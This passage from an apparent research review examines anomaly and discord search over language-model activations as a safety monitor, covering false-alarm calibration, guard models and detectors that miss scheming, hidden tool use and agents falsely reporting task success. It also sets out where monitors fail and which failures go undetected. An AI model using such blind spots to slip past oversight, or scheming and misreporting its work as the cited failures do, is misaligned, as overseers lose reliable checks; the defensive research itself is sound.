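Segmentation also removes much of the advantage of long chains. A 10,000-token chain has about 500 steps if each is a 20-token sentence, but no more than 25 if each has at least 400 tokens, as in the study by Subhnil and colleagues. A self-join over so few steps would make few comparisons, so the search would need a library of other chains. Tests of such a search should check whether it finds wrong steps better than position and length alone. The untrained distance score in that study did not outperform this baseline.

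## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Discord search is better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs than jailbreaks or faulty reasoning. When it uses a reference library, its score directly measures how far a window is from the closest one in the library. A high score is harder to interpret as a warning of harm.

### Unfamiliar compared with what

Researchers call an input "out-of-distribution" if it differs from the kind of data in some reference set. For a language model, the obvious reference set is its training data, but *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that estimating the necessary statistics from that data is impractical. The operator has to choose a smaller library as the reference set, and whether an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on that choice. Swahili is out-of-distribution for a library of English conversations, even if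 the model was trained on a lot of Swahili.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold using the nearest-neighbour method that Sun, Ming and colleagues tested on images. The method measures the distance from each reference vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The user then picks an error rate, which is roughly the share of reference data that will be wrongly flagged. With 1,000 reference vectors and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-smallest distance. A new input counts as out-of-distribution if the distance to its k-th nearest reference vector is larger than that.

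The same rule works for windows if the operator ignores matches within the same conversation when computing the library's own distances. A new conversation has no such matches in the library, so counting them would set the threshold too low and make ordinary traffic look unfamiliar.

### When harmless text is new

In Chen and colleagues' main results, the harmless test examples came from the same sources as the reference data. A harder test added 53,877 harmless examples from two sources the detectors had never seen, HellaSwag (a set of everyday scenes to complete) and a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant for help. These additions made up more than half of the harmless test examples.

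The table compares the performance of Chen and colleagues' FreqMask-KM detector before and after they recalibrated it with labelled examples. The last two columns use a threshold that flags 5% of harmless text from familiar sources.

| Model | AUROC | New harmless text flagged | Unsafe text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 → 0.986 | 92.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 97.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 → 0.973 | 73.0% → 1.2% | 5.1% → 84.0% |
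| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 → 0.978 | 15.5% → 1.5% | 13.7% → 91.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 → 0.985 | 83.2% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 97.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 → 0.969 | 12.3% → 4.1% | 29.5% → 77.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 → 0.962 | 62.2% → 2.6% | 0.4% → 68.1% |

Before recalibration, harmless text tended to score higher than unsafe text on three of the six models. On Qwen2 1.5B, the detector flagged 92% of the new harmless text and almost none of the unsafe text.

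The new sources do not explain all of this. With the threshold set to the same false-positive rate on familiar data, the same detector caught 67.5% of unsafe text on Ministral 8B in the main results but 5.1% here, and the new sources do not affect that threshold. Some of the difference may arise because the main results gave three categories of unsafe text equal weight, while this test pooled all the examples. The share of new harmless text flagged is therefore clearer evidence of the problem than the AUROC.

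The recalibration relies on the clusters into which the detector sorts safe data. Half of the new harmless examples fell into between one and three clusters, and half of the unsafe examples into between two and nine. On every model, these two groups of clusters were entirely separate. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted the scores in each cluster separately:

new score = a × old score + b

Suppose new harmless text in one cluster scores 8 and unsafe text in another scores 5. Subtracting 6 from every score in the harmless text's cluster lowers its score to 2, which correctly ranks it below the unsafe text. Subtracting 6 from the scores in every cluster would leave the order unchanged. The value of a can also be negative, which reverses the ranking in a cluster where unsafe text lies closer to the centre than safe text.

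Chen and colleagues fitted these values using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, along with plenty of familiar safe data. The recalibrated detector then did about as well as a supervised probe, which had an AUROC of 0.953 to 0.981 on the same test. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind raised the AUROC to 0.730 to 0.892.

This is a practical fix, but the detector is no longer fully unsupervised. One percent of the unsafe examples is also about 3,000 attacks and harmful texts, more than many operators will have. The experiment shows that an operator can adapt the detector to a new domain once someone has noticed it. However, the labelled harmless examples came from the same two sources as the harmless text in the test, so the effect of users introducing text from a third source remains untested.

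A discord search would probably have the same problem. Neither a harmless request from a new field nor a new kind of attack has a close match in the library, so an operator could not tell them apart by distance alone. The operator could try a similar repair by grouping the library's windows and adjusting each new score according to the group containing its nearest match. This would again need labelled examples, and it would work only if attacks and harmless new requests tended to be near different parts of the library.

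### Adding an anomaly score to a trained monitor

An anomaly score may be more useful as a supplement to a classifier. Feng and colleagues test this combination in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. Four of these involve unusual prompts, while in the other three (scheming, flattery and controlling behaviour) only the replies are unusual.

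The table shows the share of each type of failure that a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B catches, alone and with a Mahalanobis score added. In both cases, the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% |
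| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% |

The combined score is the guard model's score plus a multiple of the anomaly score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest multiple that did not reduce the share of familiar failures caught, so they needed no examples of new failures. The anomaly score helped with every kind of failure, especially jailbreaks. But both versions missed nearly all of the insecure code and most of the deception about tools.

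The gain depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the guard model caught 44.1% of failures alone and 56.3% with the Mahalanobis distance. At 0.5%, the figures were 33.7% and 34.9%. These comparisons are rough because the threshold for 0.5% depends on only about 11 of the 2,160 safe test conversations, and the paper gives two slightly different results for the combination at 1% (43.1% and 44.8%). Still, they offer little support for using the anomaly score where an operator can tolerate very few false alarms.

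Labels also contributed to the anomaly score, because the best version used activations from the guard model, which had already learned to separate safe from unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues used the original Gemma model's activations instead, average recall was 39.4%, barely above the guard model's own 38.8%. A discord search on activations from a model without safety-classifier training might add just as little.

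Training on more varied data is another possible way to prepare for new failures. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. This helped substantially with hidden tool use and scheming, but on most of the other kinds it did little better than combining the alarms of guard models that had each been trained on one extra kind. An anomaly score may therefore remain useful even with a large collection of labelled failures.

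The benchmark has only one set of harmless but unfamiliar inputs, 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. With the Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%, even though only the language was unfamiliar. With perplexity added instead, it flagged only 10.9%, and average recall still rose to 43.1%. Perplexity may be the better supplement if an operator's traffic often includes harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

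Feng and colleagues then added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance. This reduced the share of Swahili conversations flagged to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. Twenty examples can be enough because distant points greatly increase the variance in their direction. Suppose 40,000 normal conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 300 away. Adding 20 of them raises the standard deviation to about 6.8, so Swahili conversations are then about 44 standard deviations away instead of 300.

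A nearest-neighbour search would adapt more slowly. Twenty new conversations would lower the scores only of windows close to their own, so the operator would probably need many more to cover a whole language. However, the new conversations would be less likely to hide unrelated anomalies. With either method, harmful requests in Swahili might become harder to detect, and the benchmark does not test for this.

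### When the model behaves differently on similar questions

A model can arrive at its answer in an unfamiliar way even when the text it reads is familiar. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to catch this from the model's internals. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on models they had trained to behave in two ways. The models learned to answer correctly when a question mentioned one of 16 names grouped with "Alice", and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned one of 16 names grouped with "Bob".

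The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like prompts on hard questions with new names. Every test prompt therefore differed from the training prompts in both difficulty and name, but a good detector had to respond only to the change in behaviour.

The table gives the AUROC for five of the question sets, averaged over the detectors.

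| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but on Llama they performed close to chance on the other two sets. In the population questions, the correct answer was, by accident, "true" for all the easy normal examples and "false" for all the hard ones. That alone does not explain the failure on Llama, because the detectors did well on Mistral despite it. On three further sets, Llama had not properly learned the two behaviours, so poor detection there is weak evidence against the detectors.

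Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which measures how much more isolated a point is than its nearest neighbours. It is the closest of their scores to a discord search, though it does not compare windows. Its average AUROC was 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, slightly above the Mahalanobis distance's 0.816 and 0.741. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.97 across question sets and layers, so choosing between them made little difference to which anomalies were detectable.

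The distance between the two behaviours in the activations was a better predictor. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the squared distance between the centres of the two groups by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, that is, when the distance between the centres was less than a tenth of a typical activation's distance from the overall mean. A nearest-neighbour search over similar activations would have the same difficulty.

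*MAD research update 2*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that sparse autoencoder features and a neural network that reshapes the activations into a simpler distribution did no better than the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. EleutherAI decided to give the work lower priority. It considered Llama's unusual behaviour clear enough to matter in practice, even where the detectors could not find it reliably.

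The researchers' choice of trigger for the unusual behaviour also affected the results. In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version, but a detector could have succeeded just by distinguishing the two names. When Johnston and colleagues varied the names, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did worse, or no better, on every question set except modular addition. An experiment on discords that used one fixed trigger phrase could produce similarly inflated results.

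The detectors did not specifically find wrong answers either. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on Mistral the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed, compared with 0.807 where they disagreed. An alarm may be useful as a sign that the model is in a different mode, but the operator would still have to check the answer.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also reports that detectors did better when they could examine all the unlabelled test prompts before scoring any. The best of these detectors had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It looks for directions in which the new prompts vary more than the trusted ones, so repeated anomalies strengthen the signal, whereas in a self-join they hide each other. This method might therefore complement a discord search in a daily review of traffic,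 although anomalies were far more common in these tests than they would be in most deployments.

### Whether the order of tokens helps

A new topic or language can often be detected from a single token. Chen and colleagues' detectors flagged new domains from the activation at the end of the reply, and the Mahalanobis distance that flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations also used only the last token. A window search could help find one Swahili paragraph in the middle of an English document, but so could a per-token score averaged over the same window.

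The case for using windows is stronger when every part of a conversation is familiar but the arrangement is new. Suppose an assistant's library contains failed tool calls followed by apologies, and successful calls followed by reports of success. A window covering a failed call followed by a report of success might have no close match, even if each part had many.

This is close to the pretended tool success in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, where the Mahalanobis distance raised recall only to 2.7%. They explain that perplexity did no better because averaging over the conversation dilutes the few surprising tokens. Averaging over a shorter window would fix that problem without using order, but it would not help if each token were unsurprising and only the combination were strange.

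The tool example also shows that what the search flags depends heavily on what the library contains. If every stored tool call succeeded, any error would look unfamiliar, and the search would flag an honest apology as readily as a lie. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar case, in which the anomaly detector reacts to the error itself. Swahili is the only harmless unfamiliar input in the benchmark, so the benchmark does not measure how often honest replies to errors would raise alarms.

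A 20-token window may also be too short, since a long error message can separate the failed call from the assistant's claim. The operator could average the activations within each message, much as with reasoning steps, and search windows of two or three messages. To test whether this helps, researchers could build conversations from familiar messages in unfamiliar orders and compare the search with smoothed per-token scores. They should include harmless rearrangements, such as a user asking a question before pasting the document it refers to, because those may also have no close match.

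## False-alarm rates and how to set the threshold

Every series has a discord, because some window always has the largest distance to its nearest match. Finding one in a conversation is therefore not evidence of a problem. The operator needs a distance threshold that few ordinary conversations exceed.

The threshold has to come from data other than the series being tested. In *Robust Time Series Monitoring*, Senthamarai and Seth describe a matrix profile system at their company, Sentry, which sells software-monitoring tools. One of its threshold settings is the 99th percentile of a series' own distances, which about 1% of windows exceed by definition. In 28 days of hourly readings with 50-hour windows, that is about six windows, even if nothing went wrong.

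### How many windows inflate the alarm rate

Suppose the operator chooses a threshold that only 0.1% of normal windows exceed. If the windows' scores are independent, a conversation with 500 windows has a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, of at least one false alarm. With 5,000 windows, as in a long chain of thought, the chance is more than 99%. To keep it at 1% for a 500-window conversation, the operator would need a threshold that only about one normal window in 50,000 exceeds.

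Real windows overlap, so their scores are not independent. Two 20-token windows that start one token apart share 19 tokens, so if one scores high, the other probably will too. The average number of windows above the threshold is still 0.5 per conversation, but they come in runs. If a typical run has 10 windows, the average conversation has 0.05 runs, and the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 39% to about 5%.

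An operator should therefore count each run of high-scoring windows as one alarm. Senthamarai and Seth had this problem at Sentry, where one brief spike could cause repeated alerts over 50 hours because every window that included it scored high. They added majority-vote smoothing and used a forecasting model to decide when a metric had recovered.

### Ranking a conversation against clean ones

It is hard to know in advance how long the runs will be. The operator can avoid the question by calibrating on whole conversations, using a method called conformal ranking:

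1. Collect n conversations believed to be clean, none of which is in the reference library.
2. Run the discord search on each and record its highest window score.
3. Run the same search on a new conversation. Count how many of the clean scores are at least as high as its highest score, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

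Suppose nine clean conversations have highest scores of 4.1, 4.4, 4.6, 5.0, 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.3 and 7.8. A new conversation that scores 6.0 has two clean scores above it, so its p-value is 3/10. One that scores 8.2 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/10.

If the new conversation is also clean and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so its chance of ranking first is 1 in 10. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee hardly depends on which anomaly score the operator uses. With a poor score, the operator would miss more attacks but would not get more false alarms.

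With n clean conversations, the lowest false-alarm rate we can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). For 200 conversations, that is about 0.5%. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires 999 conversations, and 0.01% requires 9,999.

The ranking accounts for overlap between windows because each conversation contributes only one score. It also works when the operator searches several layers or window lengths, as long as they put the scores on a common scale and keep only the highest for each conversation. The extra searches then raise the threshold instead of the false-positive rate. A live monitor can raise the alarm as soon as one window exceeds the threshold, and the guarantee still covers the whole conversation.

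Long conversations will still trigger false alarms more often than short ones, because they have more windows. The operator could calibrate separately for different length groups, but each group would need its own clean conversations. Five groups at a 0.1% false-alarm rate would need about 5,000 clean conversations in total.

The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 200 clean conversations and the threshold set at their highest score, the average false-positive rate is 0.5%, but about one calibration set in 20 would give a true rate above 1.5%.

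*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* shows that a calibrated threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate. Its layer-jump detector was set to flag 10% of clean inputs but flagged between 12.5% and 22%, depending on the test. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, 200 clean examples in most tests. With 200 examples, the true rate would usually be between about 6% and 14%, so chance explains part of the gap. But chance alone should also have produced some rates below 10%.

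Part of the cause may be that the researchers scored each calibration example with a detector fitted partly on that example. They left the example out when fitting the final step, which combines the layers, but computed each channel's average and spread from all 200 examples. This would make the calibration examples look slightly more normal than new inputs and set the threshold too low. For the same reason, the calibration conversations for a discord search must stay out of its library.

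If the threshold is the highest score among conversations assumed to be clean, one undetected attack with a high score can raise it enough to hide others. The operator should read the few highest-scoring conversations and remove only those that are actually harmful. Removing harmless ones because they look odd would set the threshold too low.

A false-alarm guarantee for each window is much weaker than one for each conversation, because a conversation contains many windows. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) tested a method similar to discord search that converts nearest-neighbour distances into conformal p-values as data arrives. The method detected anomalies adequately but had a high false-positive rate. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading would average more than one false alarm a day on a sensor that reports once a minute.

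### Extrapolating to rarer alarms

An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 0.01% but has only 1,000 clean conversations can't set the threshold by ranking their scores. Extreme-value methods estimate the threshold by assuming the highest scores follow a smooth curve. Lan and colleagues mention two such methods for time series, SPOT and Drift SPOT, and say both need extra work to find a suitable threshold.

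Suppose 50 of the 1,000 conversations score above 6, by an average of 0.5. If the excess follows an exponential curve, the threshold for a false-positive rate q is

6 + 0.5 × ln(0.05 / q)

where 0.05 is the share of conversations that score above 6. This gives 8.0 for a rate of 0.1% and 9.1 for 0.01%.

The thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A generalised Pareto distribution (the standard choice) with a shape parameter of 0.3 has a heavier tail. It could have the same average excess but give thresholds of 8.6 for a 0.1% rate and 12.4 for 0.01%. The two curves roughly agree at 0.1%, where there are some data, but not at 0.01%, where there are almost none. If the heavier-tailed curve were correct and the operator used a threshold of 9.1, the true false-alarm rate would be about 0.07%, nearly seven times the target.

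Discord scores may also have an upper limit. In a z-normalised search of one channel with 20-token windows, no distance can exceed 8.9, so a threshold of 9.1 would never raise an alarm. The operator should fit a curve that allows for such a limit, and check the result on clean conversations not used in the fit.

### What happens when normal traffic changes

Both methods assume that future clean conversations will resemble those used for calibration. The Swahili test by Feng and colleagues showed that a threshold flagging 1% of familiar conversations can flag nearly all harmless ones in a new language. Drift SPOT subtracts a moving average from the scores, which corrects for gradual changes in their general level but not for a sudden influx of unfamiliar requests.

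Another remedy is to give some clean conversations more weight than others. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) presents a method that learns these weights from the data, with a proven limit on false alarms that does not require old and new data to be interchangeable. An operator could use a simpler version that favours recent conversations. But if a conversation's weight halves each time 100 newer ones arrive, all the stored conversations together have only about as much weight as 144 new ones. The lowest possible p-value is then about 0.7%, however many conversations the operator has stored. Reducing the weights faster helps with drift, but it raises this minimum and so rules out very low false-positive rates.

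Sequential methods combine evidence over time. A common one, CUSUM, subtracts a baseline from each score and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. With a baseline of 5, scores of 4, 6, 7, 5.5 and 8 give totals of 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 6.5. With an alarm threshold of 6, CUSUM would detect the rise at the fifth score.

*Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos with Asymptotic Bounds on False Alarm* (2020) applies this idea to nearest-neighbour distances. The average gap between false alarms is at least e^(ω₀h) steps, where h is the alarm threshold and ω₀ depends on how the scores normally vary. If ω₀ is 1, a threshold of 9.2 gives an average gap of at least about 10,000 steps. The formula assumes successive steps are independent, which is false for overlapping windows. The paper's calculation of ω₀ also requires a reference set large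 enough for normal data to have very close matches.

A million conversations a day with 500 windows each would produce 500 million steps. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, that would be 50,000 false alarms a day.

Operators can also check whether the monitor itself is getting worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, track the average error of a deployed model instead of judging individual inputs. An operator could apply their method to the discord monitor, counting each false alarm as an error.

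Before deployment, people label a sample of normal cases, and the method computes an upper bound on the usual error rate. At each later step, people label a few new cases, and another AI model labels those and many more. Suppose the AI labels give an error rate of 8% on the larger group. On the cases that people also labelled, the AI labels give 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The method adds this 3-point difference to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 11%. It then computes a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm if this bound exceeds the original upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

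If the average error rate never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit that the operator chooses, however long the method runs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues usually set this limit at 25%. For the guarantee to hold, the original sample must represent normal conditions, and people must label a random sample of new cases at every step. The AI labels do not have to be accurate.

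The method is slow to detect a change because it averages over the whole period since deployment. In one test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the tolerance at about step 280. The alarm came at about step 500. Each step used one human label and 15 AI labels, so the delay after step 280 used about 220 human labels and 3,300 AI labels. A version that used only human labels raised the alarm at about step 530.

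Detecting very small changes takes far more data. With Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest bound the paper mentions, 1,000 labelled cases leave a margin of almost 4 percentage points on the original error rate. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues use sharper bounds that should need fewer, but the method is still better suited to detecting a jump from 1% to 20% than a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

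### Why rare attacks need a very low false-positive rate

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them are harmful, and the detector catches 60% of those. It then raises 60 true alarms a day, and the table shows how many false alarms it raises at different false-positive rates. The last column gives the number of clean conversations that conformal ranking would need to guarantee each rate.

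| FPR | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.12% | 19 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.6% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5.7% | 999 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 37.5% | 9,999 |

At two minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms would take about 1,670 hours at a false-alarm rate of 5% and about 35 hours at 0.1%. Most companies could not staff the review at 5%, while the review at 0.1% would occupy four or five people.

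The table is optimistic because it holds the TPR at 60%, whereas raising the threshold normally lowers the TPR. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the neighbour-rank detector of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues caught only 19% of GCG attacks, so on a day with 100 such attacks it would raise 19 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

### Measured operating points

No one has published how many attacks a discord search catches at a given false-positive rate, so the table below covers other detectors that read activations. Liu and colleagues' figures are for Vicuna-7B, and their system also uses a language model to check alarms.

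| Detector | What it had to catch | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, best unsupervised score for each model | Harmful requests, toxic text and jailbreaks | 36–73% | 5% |
| Chen and colleagues, supervised probe | The same | 88–96% | 5% |
| Feng and colleagues, guard model with Mahalanobis distance | Seven unfamiliar kinds of failure | 45% | 1% (98% on Swahili) |
| Layer-jump detector | DAN role-play jailbreaks | 92–100% | 13–22% |
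| Doda, whole trajectory | Jailbreak templates | 97–98% | 6–15% |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, neighbour ranks | GCG jailbreaks | 93%, 74%, 19% | 5%, 1%, 0.1% |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues, pooled probe | Harmful replies after safe-looking reasoning | About 40% | 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, full TrajGuard | Twelve kinds of jailbreak | 93% of those that would have worked | About 1% |

The rows do not give a fair ranking because their attacks and harmless test data differ. Doda, for example, measured false positives on prompts chosen to sound dangerous, which is a harder test than ordinary traffic.

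The researchers also set their thresholds differently. Chen et al. and Feng et al. report the TPR at the threshold that gives a target false-positive rate on their own safe test examples, so the rate on those examples matches the target by construction. An operator has to choose the threshold in advance, as was done for the layer-jump detector, and may get more false alarms than planned.

Only one row includes a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%, and the detector in that row used harmful reference prompts. A discord search with no harmful examples would need much better scores than the unsupervised ones in the first row to be useful by itself on a large service.

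### Adding a second check

A detector that uses little compute can have a high false-positive rate if something more accurate checks its alarms. Suppose the first stage has a false-positive rate of 5%, which produces 50,000 false alarms, and catches 60 of the 100 harmful conversations. If the second stage dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, reviewers would receive about 2,500 false alarms and 54 real ones, so about one alarm in 47 would be real.

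TrajGuard follows this design and uses the language model itself to judge each alarm. On Vicuna-7B, the activation score alone raised the false-positive rate on harmless test prompts by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point when the judge was added. Both increases are relative to Vicuna without any defence, which already had a false-positive rate of 37% on XSTest's harmless prompts, which sound dangerous.

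The low false-positive rate came from the judge. When Liu and colleagues removed the activation score and ran the judge every 40 tokens, the increase was also 1.0 point. The activation score reduced the average delay from 750 to 190 milliseconds for replies of up to 128 tokens. Liu and colleagues did not report how many attacks each version stopped, so the test doesn't show whether the activation score also improved detection.

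How often TrajGuard calls the judge depends on the traffic. It averaged 0.06 calls per ordinary instruction and 0.47 per XSTest prompt. At that rate, a million ordinary instructions would need about 60,000 calls, compared with a million for a guard model that checks every prompt. If the judge classifies a passage as safe, TrajGuard resets its running score so that the same passage does not immediately trigger another call.

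A second stage can also discard real alarms. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied AI agents that report completing a task when they have not. Five language models judged customer-service conversations, and their best AUROC was below 0.65, even when some had the full task specification. They tended to treat confident statements such as "your refund has been processed" as evidence of success. A simple text classifier trained on labelled examples reached about 0.83.

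Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the reported precision and recall imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find at most about 22% of the false claims by flagging 10% of its cases. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of false claims.

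The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better, but an operator should still have people review a sample of the alarms the judge dismisses. A judge that reads only text would be an especially weak check if the operator monitors activations because the text might be misleading.

### False alarms from matrix profiles in practice

The clearest published false-alarm figures come from the *matrixprofile* documentation of Skyline, an open-source project that monitors computer systems. Skyline uses the matrix profile as the second stage of its anomaly detection, after a first stage that flags values too many standard deviations from the average. The project reviewed 859 first-stage alarms from real systems and found that 69 were genuine.

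| | Real events | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 69 | 790 | 8% |
| After the matrix profile | 50 | 93 | 35% |

The matrix profile removed 88% of the false alarms but also lost 19 of the 69 real events, or 28%. The documentation gives the false-negative rate as about 2.48%, which seems to come from dividing the 19 lost events by 766 (the 69 real events plus the 697 removed false alarms).

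These figures do not give a false-positive rate for ordinary data, because Skyline runs the matrix profile only on cases that the first stage has already flagged. Running it on every metric would be too slow. The project suggests overriding the matrix profile when the first stage has raised six alarms in a row, which would recover some long-lasting events that a discord search misses.

Sentry's account is less informative, since Senthamarai and Seth describe their own company's product and give no false-alarm rate. They show a few successful detections and say their smoothing makes alerts more meaningful. Their system combines the matrix profile with Prophet, a forecasting model that learns daily and weekly cycles. It raises an alarm if both methods detect an anomaly or if either detects one with high confidence. This design suggests that the matrix profile alone was not reliable enough for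 them, but it does not show how much Prophet helped.

### What a reviewer would see

A discord search identifies the tokens in the unusual window and the closest window in the reference library, which can give reviewers more to work with than a single score for the conversation. If the alarm is on tokens 412 to 431, the reviewer can read that passage first and compare it with its nearest match. If an unfamiliar file format caused the alarm, the reviewer might need only seconds to dismiss it.

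A smoothed per-token score can also point to a passage, but it doesn't supply an example for comparison. The multichannel search can show which channels or features differ most, which helps if those features have meaningful descriptions.

A discord locates an anomaly only approximately, because every window that contains an unusual token may score high. The reviewer should therefore see the whole run of high-scoring windows. The cause may also come before the run, since activations carry information from earlier tokens. For example, an instruction near the start of the prompt could produce an unusual passage much later.

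The nearest match may not explain much about an alarm, because a window raises one when even its closest match is far away. In a search with many channels, that match may be barely closer than hundreds of others, and showing several matches would make this clear. If the library comes from real traffic, the matches may also expose one user's conversation to someone reviewing another's, so the operator might need to use synthetic conversations or ones that users have agreed to share.

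Researchers could measure how much the marked passage and its matches help reviewers by comparing their speed and accuracy on the same alarms with and without this information.
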